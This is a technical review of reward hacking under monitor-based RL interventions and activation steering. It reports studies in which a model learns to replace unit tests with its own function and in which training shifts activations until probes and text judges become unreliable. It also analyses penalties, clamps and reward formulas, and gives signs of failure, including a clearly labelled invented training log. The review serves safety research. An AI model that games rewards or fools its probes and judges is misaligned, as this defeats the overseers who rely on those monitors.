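Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran that more demanding test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten seeds for each setting. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the same 0.5 and 3 points. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in all ten runs.

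They compared three kinds of monitor:

- a probe on the live activations of the model under training
- a larger language model that judged the text
- a simulated monitor that knew the truth but gave a wrong answer at random in a set share of cases

When a monitor flagged a reply, training either lowered the reply's reward (a *penalty*) or left the reply out of the update (*screening*).

Penalties from the simulated monitor worked best. With 90 per cent accuracy and a penalty of 3 points, the average rewards at the time when cheating usually began were

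cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

where 0.35 is the share of problems the model could solve. By this arithmetic, honest work pays more if the monitor's accuracy exceeds 1 − s/2, with s as the solving rate. The threshold is 90 per cent for a model that solves a fifth of its problems and about 75 per cent for one that solves half. Easier problems also helped without a monitor, since only 60 per cent of unmonitored runs learned to cheat on the easiest set.

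The calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random. Real monitors make systematic errors, and training can find and reinforce the replies they misjudge. With a probe or a judge in its basic form, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy prevented cheating at least as well, even though the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training.

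*Countdown-Code* (2026) also separates the effect of the penalty from that of the monitor's errors, because it uses the true reward to identify cheating. Its penalties kept cheating below 20 per cent while task performance continued to improve. Filtering cheating examples out of the data for a training stage before reinforcement learning worked better and kept cheating near zero.

Wong and colleagues found that penalties and screening based on probes failed in different ways. A penalty rewarded the model for lowering the probe's score, and the model's activations shifted until the probe became less reliable. Screening produced no such shift, but in some runs the model still learned to cheat with replies that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the text judge brought no benefit.

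Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but made the probe's score a larger part of the reward. The strongest setting used a penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight. In that setting, 40 per cent of runs degenerated. In those runs, the model gave only incorrect answers while its activations shifted to lower the probe's score. Of these experiments, this one came closest to degenerate steering, although training changed the model's own weights and used no controller.

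In a medical advice task, a basic probe penalty did not reduce how often the model agreed with patients' wrong guesses. Screening, a more sensitive threshold and easier questions together cut the rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without an incentive to agree. When the model wrote biographies and could get more reward by inventing facts, similar changes cut the rate of invention by only 9 points. The probe caught about 30 per cent of the bad replies during that training, compared with 68 per cent on its original data. An improved text judge cut the rate by 86 points. RLFR also used probes against false claims and did much better, but it had a larger model, probes trained on that model's own answers and a frozen copy of the model.

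Results also vary between runs with the same setting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* trained the same Qwen model on a similar coding task. It reported that its best methods prevented any significant increase in cheating and kept performance comparable to training without the loophole, but its abstract also warns about imperfect monitors and variation between runs. A method that fails in 30% of runs would still succeed in all three runs of a trial about a third of the time, so the ten-seed results deserve more weight.

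### How a probe becomes less reliable

To measure the shift in activations, Wong and colleagues had the probe score the same reply twice, once from the activations of the model under training and once from those of the original model. The text is the same both times, so any difference comes from changes inside the model. They call the difference *representation drift*:

drift = p(h_θ(x, y)) − p(h_0(x, y))

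Negative drift means the probe scores the live activations as more innocent than the original model's. Under the basic probe penalty, drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.12.

In the runs with a probe penalty, cheating first spread through replies that the probe misjudged even when applied to the original model's activations. The activations shifted only after cheating had become common, so a researcher who examined only the final model would see the shift and might miss the earlier cause.

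A probe can also lose reliability while training appears successful. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on replies from three earlier runs of the coding task. When they repeated those runs with this probe as a penalty, no run learned to cheat and drift was zero. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its readings changed, with drift averaging −0.32.

The problem also occurs when training uses a text judge. The judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent in the first three runs, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same replies. Wehner and Fritz cite *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), in which Gupta and Jenner found that reinforcement learning can make some activation monitors unreliable.

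### Live activations compared with a frozen copy

RLFR and the DPO experiment with toxicity probes took their scores from a fixed model, and their probes remained accurate. Other experiments computed penalties from the activations of the model being trained. The penalty on toxic comments slightly weakened its training probe, and the penalties in the coding task shifted the readings much more. Advantage Modification also used activations from the model being trained, but Wu and Tang did not report whether its direction remained accurate under the penalty.

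This pattern is consistent with the earlier argument about where the probe reads, but none of the studies trained the same model on the same task with each kind of reading. They also differ in their models, tasks, probes and amount of training. Screening complicates the pattern because it used live activations without causing drift.

The drift measurement is the closest to a direct comparison because it gives both a live and a frozen score for the same reply. If the reward had been read from a frozen copy, the negative drift in the coding task could not have raised it. The cheating that came before the drift would still have gone unpunished, because the probe was also wrong about those replies when it read the original model's activations.

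## Penalties, limits and reward design that hold steering in check

Reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model stops a controller from adding directly to its own score, but not from writing text that the probe scores wrongly. Other safeguards penalize changes to the token probabilities, cap the size of the steering vector, restrict which tokens it acts on, or combine the probe's score with a measure of text quality so that broken replies aren't rewarded.

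None of the experiments behind these safeguards trains a steering policy on a probe's score. MISVO and a robot controller learn their steering from external rewards. In two studies that steered fewer tokens, people chose the steering strength. A penalty on the prompt comes from ordinary training of a model's weights. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL come closest to this setup, because they steer towards a score computed from the activations they change.

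### A penalty on changes to token probabilities

MISVO, the method of Entesari and colleagues, fits new steering vectors for every prompt:

1. Start with a zero vector u_t at each position t of the reply.
2. Sample K replies from the steered model (16 or 32, depending on the model).
3. Score each reply with the external evaluator, and subtract the average score of the other replies to get its advantage A_i.
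4. Update every vector by u_t ← u_t + η(g_t − λF_t u_t), where η is the step size.
5. Repeat 16 or 32 times, and return the highest-scoring reply found along the way.

The term g_t is the REINFORCE estimate, the basic form of the policy gradient:

g_t = (1/K) Σ_i A_i Wᵀ(e_i − p_i)

Here W is the matrix that produces the logits, p_i lists the steered model's token probabilities at position i, and e_i has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. If the model gave "please" a probability of 0.1 and sampled it in a reply with a positive advantage, the entry for "please" in e_i − p_i is 0.9 and all the others are negative, so the update makes "please" more likely at that position.

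The term λF_t u_t pulls the vector back towards zero. It comes from expanding the KL divergence at one position for small u:

KL ≈ ½uᵀFu,  F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

with p now the original model's probabilities. The matrix F is the Fisher information. The whole expression equals half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. Two vectors of the same length can therefore distort the output by very different amounts. Suppose each entry of u raises the logit of one token. A vector of length 1 that acts on a token with probability 0.5 costs ½ × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125 nats. If it acts on a token with probability 0.001, it costs about 0.0005. A penalty on length would charge the same for both.

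MISVO estimates F from the first batch of replies, before any steering, and then keeps it fixed. The penalty also leaves out how a changed word affects the rest of the reply. Entesari and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the KL gradient shrinks with the square of the vectors' size. They give no guarantee for large vectors or for errors that build up over many updates.

With a linear probe score, the quadratic approximation would have one advantage over the true KL. The approximation keeps growing under strong steering, where the true KL levels off, so it would stop the steering strength from growing without limit in any direction that changes the token probabilities. The text stays usable only if λ is large enough, and a λ of 1 would be too small in the earlier two-word example.

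### The 100-prompt comparison

Entesari and colleagues compared several penalties on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using 100 prompts from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit posts. Best-of-n sampled 256 unsteered replies, the same number as MISVO.

| Method | Reward | Length of steering | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 |
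| Penalty on the KL itself | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on length | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,631.7 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-n | 8.89 | – | – |

The KL figures sum the divergence over all positions in replies that the original model wrote, so they don't measure damage that appears only after the steered model's own text diverges from those replies.

MISVO cut the KL by 71 per cent compared with unpenalised steering, while its vectors were only 28 per cent shorter. Since KL grows roughly with the square of vector length, the shorter vectors account for a cut of about half, and the rest presumably came from steering in less disruptive directions. Over 500 prompts and three seeds, MISVO averaged a reward of 9.29 on this model and best-of-n averaged 8.70, with little variation between seeds. This gap is less certain than the cut in KL, because rewards varied between prompts with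 a standard deviation of about 3 points.

The length penalty kept the steering so weak that the reward fell below best-of-n. A lighter length penalty might have done better, and Entesari and colleagues caution that these results don't show the best trade-off each method could reach. They also don't claim to know why penalising the KL itself worked badly, though they had warned that sampled estimates of its gradient can be very noisy.

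The KL penalty in AISP compares two distributions of steering vectors instead of two distributions of tokens. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, add random vectors at the same place as MISVO and shift their average towards the ones that earned high rewards. They expect the KL term in their objective to mitigate reward hacking. This term reduces to the squared length of the average vector divided by 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. In the 100-prompt comparison, AISP ended with the longest vectors and the largest change in token probabilities.

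The same small reward model guided the steering and graded the replies, so the reward results can't rule out reward hacking. The coherence score can't either, because it measures only how similar the prompt and reply are in meaning. Programming exercises give better evidence, because a high reward there requires code that passes unit tests. With the 1.2-billion-parameter model, MISVO passed 73.9 per cent of the tests and best-of-n passed 70.3 per cent. With Gemma3-4B, the figures were 76.1 and 73.9 per cent, and with Llama-3-8B both methods passed 73.3 per cent.

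Even an exact KL penalty doesn't favor a good reply over a bad one that is equally likely under the original model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ to show how reward then decides between them. If two outputs are equally likely under the original model and their rewards differ by Δ, the best policy produces the higher-scoring one e^(Δ/λ) times as often. Suppose the politeness probe mistakenly gives a curt reply 0.9 and an equally likely courteous one 0.7. With λ = 0.1, the controller should write the curt reply about 7.4 times as often. Raising λ to 1 reduces the ratio to about 1.2, but no increase in λ makes the courteous reply more common.

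### Hard limits on the steering vector

A clamp sets a maximum that no reward can outbid. If v has length 1, the projection v·h measures how far an activation already lies along v, and a clamp with limit m steers it no further than m:

h′ = h + (min(v·h + α, m) − v·h)v

for activations that start below m. If the probe's weights point along v, its raw score can't exceed ‖w‖m + b. With m set to the highest projection found in ordinary polite replies, the controller can't produce a score above those of real examples. It can still hold every token at that maximum, which ordinary text may never do.

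Clamping each direction separately can still allow a large total change. Suppose the controller has 100 perpendicular directions, each adding 0.1 to the probe's score per unit of strength. A limit of 5 units on each direction lets the score rise by 50, whereas a limit of 5 on the total length of the added vector would cap the rise at 5. Another option is to rescale the steered activation to its original length. This caps the raw score at ‖w‖‖h‖ + b, which may still be far above normal because natural activations rarely point straight along a probe's weights.

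Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, used both kinds of limit. They steered two open models with SAE features, clamped the steered features to between 0 and 40, preserved the length of the activations and penalised repeated tokens during generation. Together, these measures sharply lowered perplexity and reduced repetition, but the result doesn't show how much the clamp contributed. People set the steering strength, so the study didn't test the limits against a policy trained to maximise a reward.

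A learned policy worked within limits in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The policy edits the activations of a fixed network that flies small drones, so the evidence is about robots, not text. At each step it changes selected SAE features from ℓ to mℓ + c, with the gain m between 0.5 and 10 and the offset c between −0.1 and 0.1. Training used PPO and rewarded the drones' simulated behaviour. The table shows results for keeping a square formation.

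| Controller | Formation error | Flights without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Gains and offsets | 0.086 | 98.5% |
| Offsets only | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Gains and offsets, different sampling method | 3.276 | 0.0% |

The last two controllers had limits too. The offset-only version almost matched the best formation error but collided in nearly a quarter of its flights. The last controller used the same range for gains and offsets as the successful one, but it drew them from a bell curve and squashed the results into the range. The successful controller sampled from a distribution confined to the range. Das and colleagues conclude that limiting the range isn't enough alone, and that small edits can add up over many steps. They offer no formal guarantee of safety or stability. Edits can also accumulate in a language model, because each steered word becomes part of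 the input for the next.

Control Reinforcement Learning sets the tightest limit of this kind because it fixes the steering strength and lets the policy choose only the feature. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists looser limits, including a strength that a feedback controller resets for each chunk of text and a correction that moves activations back towards a model of natural activations.

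### Steering fewer tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues mainly studied how many tokens need steering. Their method applies the full steering vector at each token with probability p and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95 per cent of the reduction in toxic language achieved by steering every token. For fear and sadness, keeping three quarters of the effect required steering about 70 per cent of tokens. On Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens.

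The classifier that measured the effect could score badly written text highly. In one sample with half the tokens steered towards fear, the model moved from an old blog post to a muddled, ungrammatical account of catching COVID, and the classifier gave it a fear probability of 0.98.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested Prefix Steering, which steers only the final token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, including politeness, it often kept much of the effect of steering throughout generation, with smaller losses on tests of knowledge and mathematics. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it continued refusing without further steering. The effect could also appear late, for example in the format of a final answer after a long calculation.

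In both studies, a higher strength partly made up for fewer steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu derive the exchange rate for one attention head, with everything else held fixed. A strength λ at many positions has roughly the same effect as a strength

β = λ · (attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on the chosen position)

at one of them. If 128 positions receive equal attention and λ is 0.1, β is 12.8. A learned policy restricted to a few tokens could therefore recover much of its influence by steering them harder, unless a second limit caps the strength.

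Leaving some tokens unsteered could also keep the added vector from directly changing the reward. A vector added at the output of layer 12 affects only layer 13 and later layers, so the layer-12 activation at an unsteered token depends only on the text so far. A probe that reads layer 12 only at unsteered tokens would therefore give the same scores as a probe on a frozen copy, without running a second model. The choice of tokens would have to be fixed or random, because a policy that chose them could steer every token except those where the probe gives a high score. Neither study tried this, and it wouldn't work with a probe at a later layer, because attention carries the vector's effect from steered tokens to unsteered ones.

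### Climbing a learned value function

RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes hidden states while the model writes. It first trains a small network, the value function V, to predict from a hidden state s what reward the finished reply will receive. The training target at the last token is the score from an external reward model, and the target at each earlier token is the value of the next state. This takes a lot of data. According to Kanai and colleagues, RE-Control's developers used 349,000 prompts. During generation, the method repeatedly moves the state uphill:

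u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

where α is the step size. The value function scores the state that the edit has just changed, so this method has the same weakness as a probe at the steered layer. V learned from the states of an unsteered model, and a long climb can reach states where its predictions are wrong.

RE-Control limits the climb mainly by fixing the number of steps, k. With step size α, u can't move further than α × k times the steepest slope of V. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, varied both settings in their own version of the method. The external reward was highest at a step size of about 0.5 and 100 steps, and fell at higher values of either, although results near the peak were fairly stable. They don't plot V over the same range, but a climb that works as intended keeps raising V, so V probably kept rising beyond the peak while the external reward fell.

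Pref-CTRL changes how V learns. A margin loss trains V to score human-preferred replies above rejected ones. A second loss, the regulariser, is meant to prevent over-optimisation. It penalises the squared difference between V's scores for the model's own reply and the preferred one. The next table gives results for Vicuna-7B on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The win rates show how often each judge preferred the steered reply to the dataset's human-preferred reply.

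| Value function | External reward | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | −5.408 | 81.9 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| With margin loss | −5.358 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 72.4 |
| With margin loss and regulariser | −5.288 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 74.6 |

With the margin loss alone, the external reward rose while all three judges' ratings fell, which is consistent with mild reward hacking, as Ashrafi and colleagues suggest. Adding the regulariser reversed the drop in ratings. However, the changes are small, and on a second dataset the regulariser without the margin loss lowered the reward and two of the three win rates. The regulariser acts only while V is being trained, so it doesn't limit how far a later climb can go.

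### A penalty on the prompt alone

A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position in both the prompt and its reply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only at the prompt positions. This discourages the trained model from predicting the prompt's words differently from the original model, but doesn't restrict its reply. On three tasks, the penalty kept the rate of reward hacking below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under standard training. Accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved.

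The proposed explanation is that models learn to hack by changing how they represent the task while reading it. Two further experiments support this. In one, steering prompt tokens gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than steering reply tokens. In the other, copying prompt activations from one model to another could transfer or reduce the hacking.

These results come from training a model's weights. A controller that steers only reply tokens leaves every prediction on the prompt unchanged, so the penalty would be zero at any strength. The penalty could help only if the controller also steers the prompt, as Prefix Steering does at the prompt's last token.

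### Sums, products and thresholds

A designer can also include a measure of fluency in the reward, and the effect depends on how it is combined with the probe's score. In the example below, both scores run from 0 to 1. The sum gives the probe's score three times the weight of fluency. The threshold version gives the probe's score as the reward only if fluency is at least 0.8.

| Reply | Probe | Fluency | Sum: 3 × probe + fluency | Product | Threshold |
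|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Courteous | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Courteous but stilted | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.56 | 0 |
| "Thank you thank you thank" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The broken reply gets the highest sum. In this example, a gain of a third of a point on the probe always offsets the loss of one point of fluency, and the broken reply gains enough on the probe to offset all the fluency it loses. A lower weight on the probe would fix this, but too low a weight can remove the reason to steer, as seems to have happened with the robot arm rewarded for both speed and task success.

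When the reward is the probe score multiplied by fluency, a reply with fluency near 0 earns almost nothing, even if its probe score is near 1. Because the probe score can't exceed 1, a reply needs fluency above 0.54 to beat the courteous one. This protection depends on a bounded, non-negative probe score. With a raw linear score, a reply that gets 40 from the probe and 0.05 for fluency earns 2.0, while one that gets 2 and 0.9 earns 1.8. If the raw score is negative, lowering fluency raises the product. RLFR's product reward avoids both problems because its probe score is bounded and positive.

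The threshold ranks the courteous reply first, but it provides no signal when every sampled reply fails, because the rewards are then equal and the advantages are zero. Zhu and Zhu applied a similar rule by hand. For each length of steering, they considered only the strengths that kept at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's score on a knowledge test, and chose the one with the largest effect.

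A constraint with an adjustable weight avoids the problem of the missing signal. *IR³* (2026) proposes one for reward models that contain exploitable features. It requires that hacking be suppressed and adjusts the weight on that requirement during training. Applied to fluency, this method would raise the weight whenever average fluency was below 0.8 and lower it whenever the average was above. But an average can hide failures, because half the replies could score 1.0 and half 0.6 and still meet the requirement.

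Capping the probe's score is simpler. *ODIN* (2024), which studied reward models that favour long answers, reports that capping the reward can reduce hacking because scores above the cap add no further reward. With the probe capped at 0.7, the sum for the broken reply falls to 2.15, below the courteous reply's 2.70. *ODIN* also found that adding a KL penalty to the cap made little further difference.

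All of these formulas fail on a reply missing from the table. Suppose the controller raises the probe's score to 1.00 by steering alone and leaves the curt sentence about Tuesday unchanged. Fluency stays at 0.95, so the reply earns 3.95 from the sum, 0.95 from the product and 1.00 from the threshold, the highest value in every column.

### What each safeguard leaves open

| Safeguard | Evidence | How a probe's score could still rise without better replies |
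|---|---|---|
| Fisher or KL penalty | Learned steering, external reward | Steering in directions that barely affect the words |
| Clamp or length limit | Strength set by people | Holding every token at the limit |
| Fewer steered tokens | Strength set by people | Steering the remaining tokens harder |
| Bounded edits | Learned steering of robots | Small edits that accumulate |
| Short climb on a value function | Steering towards a score read from activations | Errors in the value function near ordinary states |
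| KL penalty on the prompt | Training of a model's weights | Any steering of reply tokens |
| Product or threshold | Arithmetic, and RLFR for the product | Fluent replies that the probe misjudges |

Combining safeguards closes several of these gaps. A cap on the total length of the steering vectors stops a controller from steering a few tokens harder and harder, and a fluency threshold catches edits that add up to broken text. The curt reply with a perfect score would still pass both checks if the probe reads steered activations and the cap leaves enough room. Scoring the reply with a frozen copy of the model, or reading the same layer at unsteered tokens, would return its score to 0.30, but neither would correct a probe that misreads the words themselves.

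## Signs of failure to watch for during training and use

Safeguards can fail without any visible error, so whoever trains the politeness controller also needs to monitor the run, whether through the model's activations, its text, or summary figures such as the KL divergence. None of the studies below involved a steering policy learning from an activation reward. Most examined models whose own weights changed in training, and one tested steering without reinforcement learning.

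### Monitoring activations as the model writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that estimates at every token whether a model is gaming the way its answer will be graded. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model they trained a "hack" adapter, a small set of extra weights, on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of replies that exploit their grading. They trained a "control" adapter on ordinary instructions. The monitor then works in four steps:

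1. At each of the last four layers, a sparse autoencoder converts the token's activation into 8,000 features.
2. Principal component analysis compresses these features into the directions along which they vary most.
3. A logistic regression estimates the probability that the activation came from the hack adapter.
4. The monitor averages the probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the reply if the result is at least 0.5.

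The harder test used adapters that were trained on mixtures of hacking and ordinary examples and were not used to train the monitor. The table gives F1 scores, calculated with GPT-4o's label for each reply as the ground truth. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags).

| Hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
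|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The perfect control scores suggest that the monitor raised no false alarms on an ordinary fine-tuned model. The other rows are harder to interpret because Wilhelm and colleagues don't report false alarms and misses separately. For example, if GPT-4o labelled 82 per cent of an adapter's replies as hacks, a monitor that flagged every reply would score 0.90. Step 3 also trains the monitor to detect which adapter is running, which may differ from detecting whether a particular reply is a hack.

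The timing of the signal depended on the model. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's hacking probability was high early and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late if its training had included few hacking examples, and was more even if it had included more. These patterns held for reasoning passages of 64 to 512 tokens. An alarm based on the opening tokens would therefore suit Llama better than Qwen. The monitor averages over the whole reasoning passage, so its result can be available before the answer. For direct answers, which the table covers, the result is available only when the reply is complete.

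The study didn't test steered models, where the controller's added vector could mislead a monitor trained on unsteered activations.

### The cost of false alarms

Wong and colleagues set their monitors' thresholds to flag about 5 per cent of honest validation examples. Suppose such a monitor also flags 90 per cent of hacks, and one reply in a hundred is a hack. Among 10,000 replies, it flags 90 hacks and 495 honest replies, so only 15 per cent of its alarms are real. If half the replies are hacks, 95 per cent of its alarms are real. The monitor is therefore unreliable for identifying the first few hacks but can help confirm that hacking has become common.

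Counting the monitor's flags over a whole checkpoint can reveal hacking even when nobody can tell which flags are right. With no hacking, 1,000 replies produce about 50 flags, give or take 7. If 5 per cent of replies are hacks, the count rises to about 92. This works only while the monitor's error rates stay the same, and Wong and colleagues found that accuracy measured before training poorly predicted success during training.

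In Wu and Tang's coding task, the average score along the "shortcut" direction rose with the rate of cheating when the model could rewrite the tests, and stayed level throughout training when it couldn't. Scores along directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed cheating less consistently, so a monitor for the wrong concept could miss a failure that another direction would show.

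### When a simple text check does as well

A small informal experiment, with single training runs on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared a probe with simpler checks. The model evaluated arithmetic expressions, and a planted bug made the grader also accept the value obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never found the bug, so the experimenter printed this wrong value in the prompt as a previous attempt, showed an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, true accuracy fell from 64 per cent to zero and the model copied the printed value every time.

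A probe on the average activation of the reply separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. The probe gave no useful warning before the reply began, since its AUC on the last token of the prompt was 0.565, close to guessing.

The experimenter next required at least four lines of working, hoping to produce a disguised hack that a probe might catch and a text check might miss. The model learned to do the calculations instead, and its accuracy rose from 78 to 91 per cent. Because the experiment never produced that kind of hack, it can't rule out that activations sometimes help.

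The F1 scores from Wilhelm and colleagues can't show whether activation monitors outperform reading the text. They used GPT-4o's judgments of the text as ground truth, so no monitor could outperform a text reader by that standard. Prasad and colleagues gave better evidence for probes. In their work, using probes to choose among corrections of false claims led to better choices than using the model's own written grades.

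The text of replies can also show that a judge is being misled. Wong and colleagues compared cheating replies from runs with and without a penalty from a language-model judge. With the judge, the share that had a block of explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5 to 21 per cent. The judge was less accurate on cheating replies with either pattern, but the correlation was only about −0.03, so neither pattern would identify a reply that had misled it. A sudden change in how often such a pattern appears is still a reason to read a sample of replies. For the politeness controller, useful counts would include replies that open with "Thank you" and replies that repeat a phrase.

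### A judge and a projection that disagreed

In a university course project, a student tested whether a model's text and its activations lead to the same conclusion about its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The project used few random seeds and was not peer reviewed. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions in which the user always begins by stating a wrong answer. One reward counted only correct answers. Another also subtracted a deference score, which GPT-4.1 mini assigned by reading the reply.

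The student's second measure was a *persona vector*, the average activation under instructions that encourage a trait minus the average under instructions that discourage it. Projecting a reply's average activation onto this vector measures how strongly the activations express the trait. Adding twice the vector at layer 20 raised the sycophancy score a judge gave the replies from 4 to 90 out of 100 while the text stayed coherent, so the direction affects behaviour.

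The table shows changes from the original model on 200 test questions. The last row is a further run, which also penalised the projection.

| Reward in training | Deference score | Projection | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −2.97 | −0.06 | +3.5 points |
| With deference penalty, first seed | −4.43 | +0.29 | +5.0 points |
| With deference penalty, second seed | −7.48 | +0.22 | +8.0 points |
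| With deference and projection penalties | −1.69 | −2.76 | +0.5 points |

With the deference penalty, the judge found less sycophancy, but the projection rose, indicating more. The rise is statistically reliable but small, about a tenth of the projection's standard deviation across replies.

To find the cause, the student also ran the first seed's replies through the original model. Their projection was 0.32 higher than that of the original model's own replies, almost the same as the 0.29 rise measured in the trained model. Nearly all of the rise therefore came from the words the trained model wrote rather than from a change in how it processed them. The judge and the persona vector gave different results for the same text, and the experiment doesn't establish which was right.

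The run in the last row used an activation reward without a learned steering policy. During training, the projection was computed with the student's adapter switched off, which makes the student a frozen copy of the original model. The projection fell by more than one standard deviation, but the deference score didn't change significantly. About 73 per cent of the fall came from the text, and the rest came from changes inside the trained model. Those internal changes couldn't affect the reward, so they were presumably a side effect.

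This looks like reward hacking through the text, which a frozen copy does not prevent. The way the student combined the penalties probably encouraged it, because one standard deviation of projection counted as much as the judge's entire range and the projection penalty had no limit. The student ran this version only once and tried no other weights.

### Damage that a fluency score misses

Fluency scores can stay high even as replies stop answering the question. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of steering, prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma-2 models and measured eleven side effects, including social bias, wrongly refused requests, and losses in fluency, relevance, knowledge and mathematics. Some of the steering vectors were trained, but none with an activation reward.

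GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the target concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, with instructions to ignore relevance when rating fluency. The researchers chose each adjustable method's strength to maximise a combination of the three scores. The table gives changes from the unsteered 9-billion-parameter model on English prompts.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
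|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR: strength varies by token | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer: a second network produces the vector | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| RePS: vector learned from preferences | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1: vector learned from examples | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| LAT: main direction of difference between examples | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

On their respective scales, ReFT-r1's fluency score fell by about a tenth of the range and its relevance score by nearly half of the range. A customer-service model with the same losses would write readable replies that didn't address the customer's refund request. LAT, however, lost more fluency than relevance.

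A test in one language can also miss damage. On the 2-billion-parameter model, RePS added nearly as much of the concept in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish (0.89 on average) as in English (0.92). But it reduced relevance by 0.82 in those languages, compared with 0.48 in English, and fluency by 0.43, compared with 0.17.

Yang and colleagues also rescale each of the eleven side effects to run from 0 to 1 and then average them. A method that lost all relevance but damaged nothing else would average only 0.09, lower than the 0.12 that A-PSR scored on the larger model, so the average can rank a useless model above a slightly damaged one. The separate measures also ranked the methods differently. On the larger model, the ranking by wrongly refused requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

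The judge's scores for individual replies are noisy, so averages over many replies are more reliable. In an earlier validation of the same instructions, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between two people's ratings.

### An invented training log

The log below is invented, with numbers chosen to fit the arithmetic and experiments described so far. The politeness probe reads the layer that the controller steers, and each unit of steering strength adds 0.8 to the probe's raw score. A judge that is not part of the reward rates each reply from 0 to 10 on how well and how courteously it answers the customer.

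| Step | Probe reward | Strength | KL per token | Perplexity under unsteered model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.770 | 1 | 0.05 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 0.920 | 2 | 0.20 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 300 | 0.985 | 4 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 0.999 | 8 | 1.60 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The replies improve up to step 200. The first sign of failure is a drop in the judge's score from 6.5 to 4.5 at step 300. The probe reward is still rising then, and perplexity has returned to its starting value, which could be mistaken for a recovery.

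KL has been rising since the start, through good steps and bad. A high KL doesn't by itself indicate failure. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward that drew partly on the models' own current activations, updating the reward model throughout. These models moved further from the originals than models trained with a standard reward, but scored higher on AlpacaEval. Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate was 34.5 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent with the standard reward.

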